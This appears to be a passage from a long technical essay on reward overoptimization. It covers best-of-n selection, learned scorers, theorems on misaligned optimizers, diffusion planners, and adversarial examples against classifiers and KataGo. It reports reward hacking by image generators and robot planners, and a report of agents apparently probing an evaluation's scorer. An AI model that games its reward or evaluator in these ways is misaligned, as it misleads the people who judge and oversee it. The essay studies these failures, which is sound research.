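The amount of optimization is easy to bound. Replace each rating by its percentile u among the model's answers, so that u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The largest of n such percentiles has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is

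log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this common formula is an upper bound on the divergence for a language model, because the model can write the same answer more than once. A model that always wrote the same answer would have a divergence of zero for any n.

Best-of-n also cannot make any particular answer more than n times as likely as before. The table uses natural logarithms:

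| n | Upper bound on divergence | Highest chance of returning a one-in-a-million answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.0004% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.0064% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.10% |

The reward tilt has no such cap. In the earlier toy calculation, freak images that the prior produced once in a million samples made up 99.8% of the output at λ = 2. Best-of-n would need an n of about 693,000 to return equally rare answers half the time.

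Despite this difference, best-of-n can closely approximate a tilt that uses percentiles as its ratings. Khalaf and colleagues propose setting n to 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. The tilt has the smallest possible divergence for a given average percentile, and this method's divergence is within 0.007 of it. Best-of-n is therefore a reasonable test of the optimization that reward guidance is meant to perform.

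### Why more answers can mean worse ones

If the scorer measured true quality exactly, drawing more answers could never lower the average quality of the chosen answer, because the best of 100 answers is at least as good as the best of the first 10. On HumanEval, where tests serve as an almost perfect scorer by identifying working programs, the unguided CodeGen-350M solved twice as many tasks in 100 attempts as in one.

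An imperfect scorer creates a winner's curse: the highest-rated answer has often benefited from a favourable error, just as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value. This alone doesn't make the answers worse. In the earlier bell-curve calculation, where true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer's expected quality rises from 0.73 above average at n = 4 to 1.66 at n = 64 and 2.30 at n = 1,024.

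Picking the top-rated answer from a larger sample can lower true quality only if answers near the top of the ratings are worse than those somewhat lower down. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the answer's rating percentile as a fraction, so quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. If the best possible answer scores 1, their formula gives the top-rated of n answers an average quality of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12, 0.32 at n = 80 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. Over the same range, the chosen answer's average percentile rises from 50 to 99.9.

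Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that average quality either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. The theorem seems too general, because it allows quality to depend on the rating in any bounded way. For example, if answers are good only when their ratings lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, the chance of choosing a good one is 41% at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 99% at n = 500. A decline at moderate n would therefore not necessarily continue.

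Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a bound on the damage from the scorer's average error. If ε² is the mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers, then the mean squared error on chosen answers is at most nε², because selection makes no answer more than n times as common. The average size of the error is therefore at most

√(n · ε²)

With ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.04 at n = 4 and 0.64 at n = 1,024. Huang and colleagues combined this growing term with one that shrinks as n grows, because good answers become easier to find. They also constructed cases where the damage grows at about this rate. These are worst cases, and a scorer with the same ε could make only harmless errors.

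### Experiments with an independent judge

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-n on questions with known answers, so the judge was a check for correctness. The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The scorer was OASST, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They increased n from 1 to 512:

| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
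|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On all three tests, the turning point came before n = 512. One example suggests why. The scorer ranked a long, step-by-step solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000 answers, although it halved the wrong person's amount of laundry and got 50 pounds instead of 100. A short, correct answer to another problem came 976th. The wrong solution also omitted the required final line, so part of the measured fall may come from answers the marking procedure couldn't read.

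Yu and colleagues then changed how an answer was selected from the same candidates. They trained a small network to reproduce the scorer's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted a penalty from an answer's rating when the network reproduced its features poorly. Accuracy at n = 512 rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard. Selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, so the scorer's ratings were making selection worse on those questions.

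OASST predicts preferences, while the judge checks correctness. Khalaf and colleagues avoided this mismatch by following the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in 2022. They treated a larger learned scorer, AlpacaRM, as the true measure and trained small scorers to reproduce its choices between pairs of answers. Each of the 800 prompts had 12,600 candidate answers. With some of the small scorers, the AlpacaRM rating of the chosen answer rose and then fell as n increased, so overoptimization can also occur when a scorer is trained to match the measure used to evaluate it. However, AlpacaRM is only a stand-in for human judgement.

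A gentler version of the method, soft best-of-n, draws one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(λ × rating). Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 summaries after reversing the relation between rating and quality at the top of the scale. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-chosen λ improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They needed true ratings to find that λ.

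Softening helps less when the scorer's errors are less regular. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It found that as n, the number of candidate actions, increased, selection increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic ratings. At n = 75, no single degree of softening both maximized safe task completions and minimized constraint violations under every type of scorer error.

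### Failures without gradients, and their size

Best-of-n uses no gradient and selects exactly, so these falls cannot come from pixel-level attacks or from a sampler whose output doesn't match its target distribution. They mean that the scorer and the judge rank the model's own answers differently, which is firmer evidence of overoptimization than a garish picture made with CFG.

The errors are also fairly common. If best-of-512 returns an overrated wrong answer half the time, the model must write such answers at least once in about 740 attempts on average. The generative prior offers little protection against these mistakes because they are part of the model's ordinary output. They are more like a picture scorer's bias toward vivid colour than like invisible noise.

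At n = 512, accuracy was 10% below its peak on GSM8K, 26% below on MATH-500 and 90% below on BIG-Bench Hard. Training the larger Janus-Pro image model on HPS lowered its realism rating by 13%. These figures are only roughly comparable because each answer is scored as right or wrong, and the image figure is measured from the model before this training, not from a peak. Text chosen by best-of-n also stays as fluent as the model's other answers, whereas strongly guided images can become incoherent.

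Other scorers held up much better. Huang and colleagues applied best-of-8,192 to answers from Phi-3-Mini, another small language model, and measured the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer:

| Scorer | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
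| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only OASST left the answers worse than unselected ones, and on MMLU its loss was about as large as the margin of error. Even where accuracy rose overall, it could have peaked at a smaller n and fallen by n = 8,192. To check for this, Huang and colleagues also ran a selection method designed to resist overoptimization. On GSM8K, this method gained 12.0% with Llama-RM and 12.4% with Armo-RM, no better than ordinary best-of-n, so neither scorer showed a clear sign of lost accuracy. With OASST, it gained 0.9%, where ordinary best-of-n had lost 5.6%.

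This supports the optimists' view that a better scorer can move the point of failure beyond the range people use. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the largest scorer wasn't the best on MMLU or MATH, and the scorers also differ in their training data. The results also don't show how well these scorers would hold up under much stronger optimization. The divergence bound at n = 8,192 is about 8, and doubling it would take about 25 million answers to each question. Reinforcement learning could reach that divergence without drawing so many answers to any one question.

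## Thin scorers and rich values

One objection is that the failure of HPS and OASST under optimization may tell us little about an AI with learned values, because these scorers are "low-dimensional" while a capable AI would learn a rich model of what people want. "Low-dimensional" could describe a scorer's output, its inputs or the judgements it learned from, and the objection is much stronger in some of these senses than in others.

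### What "low-dimensional" can mean

Every scorer used for guidance outputs a single number. That isn't a defect in itself, because a utility function does too, however much it takes into account. Anyone choosing between two plans has to rank one above the other.

A scorer can also use few features. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates how attractive a picture is, uses CLIP to condense the picture into 768 numbers, and a small network then turns those numbers into a rating. Training the small network further cannot make the rating respond to anything the 768 numbers leave out. The predictor also doesn't take the user's request as input.

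Finally, even a large network can be trained on judgements that cover few of the things people care about. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a preference scorer on a 27-billion-parameter model that takes in the picture and the request. They trained it on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models. The scorer's features are rich, but each vote records only which picture someone preferred, and a voter may not check whether every requested object is there.

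(The number of dimensions in the data is a separate matter that affects how far CFG overshoots.) An AI trained on most of the world's text would probably have plenty of features, so the objection depends mainly on how much of human value its training judgements would cover.

### Why an omission could be ruinous

The argument that thinness causes the failure is that if a rating omits something people care about, an optimizer can sacrifice it without lowering the rating, and will do so whenever that frees resources for something the rating includes.

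*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this into a theorem. It describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. Physical limits prevent all the attributes from rising together indefinitely. The optimizer's rating depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. The optimizer changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the rating as high as it can go.

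If the world settles into a final state, every unrated attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimizer could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise the rating. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. By the main theorem, however, true utility can end below any given level, provided that some unrated attribute can fall far enough. This result holds exactly when, for every utility level, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any very large change to the world must be either impossible or bad.

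Suppose a recommender system affects ad revenue, A, and community well-being, B, each measured from a reference level so that it can be negative. The two share a budget, A + B ≤ 10. Too little of either does harm, and the harm doubles with each unit lost:

U = −2^(−A) − 2^(−B)

The system's rating depends only on A:

| Stage | A | B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
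| Gains used up | 8 | 2 | −0.25 |
| End, if B cannot go below 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| End, if B cannot go below −10 | 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

The system helps at first, because revenue was too low. After that it does more and more harm, and only the floor on well-being limits the damage. This result depends on the harm accelerating. If utility were A + B, every state that used the whole budget would have a utility of 10, so trading well-being for revenue would never reduce utility.

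Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is milder. It has four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100, and utility is the sum of the attributes. Optimizing a score that counts only two of them, weighted equally, gives a utility of 14.1, compared with a best possible 20.

The theorem concerns attributes with no weight at all, which is the kind of mistake Grace thought learning from examples would avoid. The two-attribute case supports her distinction. Suppose the rating includes the harm from low well-being at only a tenth of its proper weight. The rating is then highest at A = 6.7 and B = 3.3, where true utility is −0.11, better than at the start. Even at a hundredth of the proper weight, true utility ends at −0.32, and how low well-being could go no longer affects the result.

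However, this protection works only if the rating falls steeply as well-being runs out, including in states nobody has seen. Near the starting state, an extra unit of revenue is worth 64 times as much as an extra unit of well-being. A scorer that learned this ratio and applied it everywhere would cover both attributes and rate ordinary cases correctly, but optimizing its score would still drive well-being to its floor. A scorer can therefore cover every value and still fail if it extrapolates badly.

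Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. If the optimizer must hold the unrated attributes fixed, a suitable rating cannot rise unless true utility rises too. The generative prior does something loosely similar for pictures by penalizing unusual changes. Alternatively, people can keep revising which attributes the rating includes, which works if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often they make revisions.

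### Why a richer scorer might be no safer

A scorer with more inputs can also be wrong in more directions. Suppose the slope of a rating is typically wrong by 0.001 for each of n inputs. An optimizer that moves a total distance of 1 in the most favourable direction then gains about 0.001 × √n in undeserved rating. That is 0.028 for 768 inputs and 0.89 for the 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512 picture.

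This only partly counts against richness, because correct slopes also add up over many inputs. A thin scorer may not avoid the problem either. The aesthetic predictor takes in 768 numbers, but CLIP computes them from pixels, so a gradient can exploit CLIP's errors as well.

Broad judgements can also mislead. People value money largely for what they can do with it, and a scorer that treated their ratings as a measure of what is good in itself might favour a plan that accumulates money and never spends it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that confusing means with ends in this way can cause severe misalignment in a constructed example, even though the training comparisons connect every state. Such a scorer leaves nothing out, but the paper argues that even slight confusion can be enough to cause severe misalignment.

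However many criteria it uses, the AI still has to choose one plan. If 20 scorers each rate a different aspect of a plan, some rule must combine the ratings, and that rule is also a scorer that can be wrong. Preferring a plan only if it is better on all 20 aspects would avoid trading one against another, but if the ratings were independent, this rule would rank one of two random plans above the other only about once in 500,000 comparisons.

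### Adding criteria to a preference scorer

Ban and colleagues' experiments come close to a direct test of broader judgements. They used reinforcement learning on FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, and added criteria to the reward one at a time. Two language models then compared the trained model's pictures with the original model's on 1,000 requests from real users. A win rate of 50% means no overall improvement:

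| Training reward | Arena scorer, judged by Gemini | Arena scorer, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| With presence checks | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% |
| With presence and absence checks | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% |
| With a veto on known hacks as well | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% |

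With the preference scorer alone, the rating kept rising while the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. As the omission argument predicts, they increasingly left out things the user had asked for, though with the Arena scorer they stayed at least as attractive as the original model's. The underlying problem is probably what the votes measured. Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single number, which lets gains in beauty make up for lost content, but a single number would do no harm if it gave missing content enough weight.

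The presence checks are yes-or-no questions about the requested content. A language model wrote about 18 of them in advance for each request, and a vision-language model answered them for each picture. The checks restored much of the missing content, but the generator began adding objects that made the answers more obvious. One request asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Presence checks without the preference scorer had a win rate of only 36.6%.

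The absence checks penalize unrequested content. When Ban and colleagues applied them to every request, the checks removed harmless background detail and in one case left a blank white background. The researchers therefore applied them only when the request seemed to call for strict adherence, which raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%.

They then examined 205 of this model's failures and found two recurring hacks. The model added garbled text to pictures, and it drifted toward photographic realism when users had asked for another style. They built a detector for each hack. When a detector found its hack in a picture, it cancelled any positive reward from the preference scorer, but pictures that passed got no extra reward.

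The veto did not raise the overall win rate. The new model won more often on faithfulness and clean text, but it clearly lost to the original on 234 requests, up from 204 for the previous model. Both models lost on only 92 requests, which is probably why averaging their weights helped. The averaged model still won only 30% of the comparisons on those 92 requests.

The need for this veto could count for or against richness, depending on why the preference scorer missed the hacks. In favour of richness, the faults lay in things the reward barely measured, and most of the added criteria improved the result. Against it, voters could easily see garbled text and wrong styles, yet 5 million votes and two sets of checks had not stopped the generator from exploiting these faults. Ban and colleagues identified the hacks only after optimization had produced them, so the veto is better evidence for revising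 a scorer than for starting with a complete one.

Another comparison strengthens the second reading. Rewarding pictures for passing the detectors, instead of using the detectors as a veto, lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 52.6%, so an extra criterion can itself be exploited.

The study has some weaknesses. Each win rate comes from the best of five checkpoints, so the table shows peak quality but not what happened afterward. Gemini models wrote the checks and judged most of the comparisons. Live votes by people are better evidence of a real gain. In those votes, the model's Arena rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with both sets of checks, and to 1,202 after averaging, though the last difference is within the margin of error.

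### Several scorers at once

Hong and colleagues found that combining two rewards helped only partly. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four rewards in gradient-based training of Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. They first measured how often each scorer correctly predicted which of two pictures people preferred. CLIP was right 60% of the time and HPS 73%, while two newer scorers, ICT and HP, reached 88%.

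During training, the share of pictures that beat the original model's on all four ratings collapsed quickly when the training used a single rating, and it also fell sharply when the training used weighted sums of all four. Each scorer led to a different kind of damage. CLIP produced pixelated textures, HPS produced oversaturated colour and vertical stripes, HP damaged edges, and ICT made pictures too smooth. These patterns stayed much the same when the training method changed, which is good evidence that they came from errors in the scorers. Even the two more accurate scorers caused damage, though ICT's was the mildest.

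In the main run, an automatic inspector based on GPT-4o removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, restoring an earlier version of the generator each time. Training on ICT and HP then continued to step 800 without visible collapse. Removing scorers made training more stable here, so the number of scorers is a poor measure of richness.

At Ba and colleagues' best checkpoints, training on HP alone improved 13.7% of pictures on all four ratings, compared with 13.4% for the best of four weighted mixtures. Their full method reached 17.1%. They had developed ICT, HP and one of the two datasets used to measure accuracy in earlier work, so other tests might separate the strong scorers from the weak ones less sharply.

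They attribute reward hacking partly to the usual training loss, a constant C minus the weighted ratings. They argue that using the same C for every request pushes some pictures past the highest rating a good picture can get. But C has no effect on the gradient, so changing it would not change the training. Ordinary training may differ from their method mainly in having no stopping point. Their method generates 50 pictures for each request, keeps those that no other picture beats across the ratings, and initially trains the generator toward them. Some of its success may therefore come from limiting optimization, which could also help with a single scorer.

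### Larger scorers and more data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of scorer size on text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). For best-of-n, they fitted the true gain with the formula

d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the original model. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors use it up. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If a better scorer halved β and left α unchanged, the peak would be twice as high and would come at four times the divergence. With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, both coefficients changed smoothly with the scorer's size, and larger scorers reached higher peaks. None of this removes the peak, since any positive β eventually turns the gain into a loss.

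More training data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simple model the true gain cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons used for training, K is the allowed divergence, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Training gives the scorer no information about other answers, so the optimizer can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve grows only as about √(2 log N).

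To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter scorer as the true measure and trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain closely followed √(log M), which fitted much better than M or √M. For the smallest scorer, plain log M fitted almost equally well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

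Ban and colleagues saw a similar pattern in images. The win rate was 53.7% with a scorer trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with 5.6 million. Training on 560 times as many votes raised the win rate by about ten percentage points.

The more hopeful part of Aouad and colleagues' proof, which shows what is achievable, uses a scorer that rates each answer at its expected true quality, given the comparisons. The average rating of the chosen answers then equals their average true quality, however hard the optimizer searches. Unfamiliar answers get only average ratings, so more optimization eventually stops helping but does not reduce quality on average. Limited data alone therefore causes a plateau, and quality declines only if the ratings are more confident than the data justify. Yu and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar answers made an ordinary scorer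 more like the one in the proof. The proof's guarantee depends on correct assumptions about how quality varies among unseen answers, which are hard to check for plans unlike any that people have judged.

### If richness only delays failure

Delaying the failure is valuable if enough optimization to be useful can happen first. The image generators in these studies improved by human judgement, despite exploitable errors in their scorers, because training stopped early enough or people revised the reward. The same could be true of an AI with learned values, if its tasks did not require much stronger optimization than its scorer could handle.

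Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how search and the scorer would have to grow together. They recommend letting the divergence grow in step with log(pM). Since best-of-n has a divergence of about log n, an AI that chose among a thousand times as many plans would need about a thousand times as many comparisons. Computers can generate plans much more easily than people can judge them, so search could easily outgrow the scorer. A scorer that generalized from a few principles might need far fewer judgements, since the formula assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to that of any other.

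Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. They say their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, which would include one learned from very rich data. But they also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. If they are right, richer values could raise the safe level of capability, but developers would still need to know that level and keep the system below it.

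## Free search over pixels and search limited by the physical world

An image optimizer can set every pixel to any value, so it can produce whatever pattern its scorer rates too highly. An agent has to bring about outcomes through physics, with limited time, materials and skill. Perhaps no sequence of actions leads to most of the situations its scorer would overrate. If so, degraded images make acting on learned values look more dangerous than it is.

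How much physical limits help depends on which options they remove. Suppose a scorer gives equally high ratings to 1,000 options that deserve them and a million that don't. A random choice is good about one time in a thousand. If the limits rule out half of the good options and 99.99% of the bad ones, 500 good and 100 bad options remain, and a random choice is good five times in six. If the limits remove the same share of both groups, the odds don't change. However, if the mistaken ratings are higher than the deserved ones, a strong enough optimizer will choose a bad option as long as even one remains.

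### Where the limits apply

A planning agent writes candidate plans, and a learned world model predicts the result of each. A scorer rates the predictions, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest rating. Cameras or other sensors then record the actual result, and a scorer can rate those readings too.

An agent can write down a plan that is physically impossible. The plan is a list of numbers in a computer's memory, so an optimizer can route a robot through a wall as easily as it can turn a pixel red. If the world model wrongly predicts that the robot will arrive, the scorer rates an outcome that cannot happen. The rating may even be correct, since arriving would be good. Physical limits take effect only when the robot moves, after the agent has chosen its plan.

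To get a high rating for a camera image, an agent must arrange real objects and light in front of the lens, which rules out most patterns of pixels. This limit no longer applies if the agent can alter the stored image and set the pixels directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the real-world actions of agents in one evaluation seemed aimed mainly at understanding the evaluation's scorer, although that scorer was not a learned model of values.

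### The harmless-failure argument

In the 2022 dispute over faces, a defender of diffusion models argued that a dangerous plan is analogous to a highly realistic picture of a skeleton when someone had asked for a happy person, not to a grotesque face. In this view, a diffusion planner that pushes too hard toward its target produces an unrealistic plan, which fails. A dangerous plan would work but lead to a terrible outcome, because the scorer fails to distinguish good futures from bad ones.

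The defender proposed to keep retraining the scorer as the planner improves. The defender also pointed out that networks could recognise images very well long before other networks could draw realistic ones. If the same holds for plans, judging a plan may be easier than producing a realistic one.

The same side of the dispute conceded that strengthening the discriminator's influence in a diffusion planner produces trajectories that are rated higher but are less realistic, which is the trade-off in the reward tilt. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that unrealistic plans do no harm.

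A plan can be wrong about what will happen or about how good the outcome would be. Acting on the plan exposes the first kind of error. If a robot hits a wall that its world model predicted it would pass through, engineers can add the collision to the model's training data. But when a bad outcome happens exactly as predicted, the world model has no error to correct. Experience therefore tends to remove unrealistic plans and leave realistic ones that the scorer rates wrongly. If the scorer stays the same, a better world model could turn plans that would have failed harmlessly into plans that succeed at the wrong thing.

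An impossible plan can also begin with possible steps. A crew that plans to demolish a bridge and build its replacement in one night will fail to build the replacement, but may still demolish the bridge.

### How a diffusion planner uses guidance

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates plans for simulated robots. It treats a plan as a table with one column for each moment, containing the robot's state and its action. The sampler removes noise from the whole table at once. A second network, J, learns from the same recorded trajectories to predict a plan's total reward, and its gradient shifts each sampling step to

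μ + λ · Σ · ∇J(μ)

where μ is the step's unguided result and Σ is the variance of the noise. This is reward guidance with plans in place of pictures. The robot performs the first action and then makes a new plan from wherever it has ended up, so it never has to follow the later part of an unrealistic plan.

Earlier planners learned a model of how single actions change the world and passed it to a powerful optimizer, which often returned plans that looked like adversarial examples. Many researchers therefore fell back on weaker methods, such as trying random sequences of actions. Janner and colleagues designed Diffuser to avoid this problem. It learns what whole plans look like, so realism affects planning from the start.

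When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a model of the world inside a conventional optimizer called MPPI, the combination performed no better than random. MPPI also did badly in mazes when it had an exact model of the physics, averaging 16.2 compared with 119.5 for Diffuser, on a scale where scores above 100 beat a reference expert. The failure with Diffuser as the model may therefore be due to poor search rather than to the optimizer exploiting the model's errors.

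### What happens as the guidance weight rises

Success in planning tends to rise and then fall with the guidance weight, much as image quality does. *SkillDiffuser* (2023) describes a planner that uses a form of CFG to steer robots toward learned skills. Its success rates at five guidance weights were:

| Guidance weight | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39.3% |
| 1.2 | 46.7% |
| 1.8 | 38.9% |
| 3.0 | 39.0% |
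| 5.0 | 33.5% |

These figures come from only five episodes for each of three random seeds, so the small differences mean little. The peak is at a very low weight by the standards of image generation.

*DynaGuide* (2025) reports the same pattern for a simulated robot arm at a desk. A learned model predicts how the scene will look after the planned actions, and guidance favours actions whose predicted result resembles images of the desired outcome. On a task that involved turning on a switch, success increased with guidance strength until the guidance was strong enough to cause instability. Repeating each denoising step several times allowed stronger guidance without spoiling the robot's movements. Repetition doesn't correct the learned model, so part of the instability probably came from the sampler.

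Guidance can also lower a robot's success rate in unfamiliar conditions. On altered versions of standard robot tasks, *VG-Steer* (2026) reports an average success rate of 26.3% without steering and 19.4% with a method that relied only on gradients. *ReGuide* (2026) found that guidance raised the success rate on one task by 4.4 percentage points if it switched off whenever the predicted state was far from the training data. Leaving it on in those states cut the gain to 1.4 points, probably because the guidance signal is unreliable there.

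These results alone don't establish overoptimization, because a drop in success doesn't show whether the rating kept rising. Still, errors in the scorer are a plausible part of the explanation. *LRT-Diffusion* (Sun and Cheng, 2025) describes how a policy's proposed actions can drift away from recorded behaviour, where value estimates are reliable.

### Why guided plans become unrealistic

One cause is the approximation that Dandapanthula and Boffi studied in image guidance, which replaces the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) with the average reward. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that networks trained to predict reward from noisy plans make the same substitution. They argue that at some noisy plans the resulting error in the guidance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions,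 which would make long plans for complicated robots especially vulnerable to it.

The proposition seems too general. If plans follow a bell curve and reward rises linearly with distance travelled along one axis, the two quantities differ only by a constant. Their gradients are identical in any number of dimensions, so the approximation introduces no error.

Some unrealistic plans also appear without any reward guidance. Lee and Choi gave Diffuser only a starting point and a goal in a maze, and some of its plans went through walls. To correct this, they looked up recorded trajectories similar to the current plan, then projected the plan onto the main directions in which those trajectories vary. In a harder maze with a simulated ant-like robot, this method raised a two-level planner's average score from 55.3 to 86.7. The original planner had often placed intermediate goals on routes that passed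 through walls. The method left the reward predictor unchanged, so the improvement is evidence of faults in the generator or the sampler.

Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, describe what happens when guidance overpowers the prior. Let d be a plan's distance from the set of realistic plans, g the part of the guidance that pushes directly away from that set, and c an upper limit on the prior's pull. For small enough steps, they prove that the plan's expected squared distance from the set grows if

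d · (g − c) > R/2

where R limits the effect of random noise. They call the result manifold rupture. The guidance in their analysis comes from a safety cost, such as one for entering a forbidden area, and that cost could be perfectly accurate. The plan can still become physically impossible.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues is the best evidence here against the harmless-failure argument. They placed a forbidden region near a narrow corner of a maze and ran 100 episodes with each method. One planner used safety guidance to steer away from both the region and the walls, but it produced an impossible path through the region. Yang and colleagues then replaced the guidance with a route search over a map of recorded states, with the unsafe states removed. The share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 40–50% to 98%. Failed runs could end in a timeout, but also in a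 collision with a wall or entry into the forbidden region, which was the harm the guidance was meant to prevent.

### Searching only realistic plans

Engineers can avoid many impossible plans by generating several plans without guidance and choosing the one that a learned critic scores highest, a form of best-of-n. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and found that this method did best overall, although CFG did slightly better in a simulated kitchen. They suggest that selection works well when the training data contain many nearly optimal examples, which their kitchen data lacked but their maze data had.

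The robot-arm experiments in *DynaGuide* fit this explanation. When the training data for the robot's policy contained only 1% of the original examples of turning on the switch, guidance still succeeded 40% of the time and did better than choosing the best of five samples. Selection can't produce a behaviour that appears in none of the samples. But guidance toward unfamiliar behaviour is also unreliable. In *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025), planners trained on paths with fixed start and end points often produced poor or impossible paths when the path had to pass through an additional goal.

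Another approach is to detect unrealistic plans and repair them. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) introduces a measure of how well a planner can restore a given plan, and proves that, under certain conditions, this measure identifies unreliable plans with few errors. Its analysis covers only a simple maze, where an impossible plan is easy to define as one that crosses a wall. Even a perfect detector would not change the ratings of realistic plans.

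These methods make a planner more useful, but they also remove the failures that the harmless-failure argument depends on. The remaining question is whether optimizers still find a scorer's errors when all their options are real.

### Printed objects that fool classifiers

Early adversarial images often stopped working when someone printed them and photographed them from a new angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this by changing the optimizer's target. Instead of raising the classifier's confidence in a single image, they raised the average of

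log p(chosen wrong class | photograph)

over many simulated photographs of the same object. The simulations varied the angle, distance and lighting, and allowed for errors in printing. A penalty kept the object's appearance close to the original.

They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, altering only the surface colours, and took 100 photographs of each. People would have recognised both objects easily, but the classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in ten.

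Physical limits prevented some of the deception. The baseball fooled the classifier into choosing the intended class much less often than the turtle did, and a pattern that must survive changes of viewpoint generally needs more visible alterations than one that must work only in a single digital image. But the search still found patterns that met these extra conditions. The optimizer had full access to the classifier, which an outside attacker might lack but an agent that plans by optimizing its own scorer would normally have.

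Colouring a surface is still a fairly free search, because a printer can place almost any colour at almost any point. The turtle shows that a fooling input can exist in the physical world, but not how often an agent would come across one while pursuing an ordinary goal.

### Legal moves that beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go puts much stricter limits on the optimizer. A player can place only one stone at a time, on an empty point, and an opponent replies to each move. KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, uses a learned network to estimate who is winning. It searches ahead using the exact rules of the game, so its search contains no impossible positions.

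In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to defeat the Go program KataGo. It could query KataGo's network during training and play, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program was not a strong Go player, but it led KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, including ones where a large ring of KataGo's stones was about to be captured. A human expert learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

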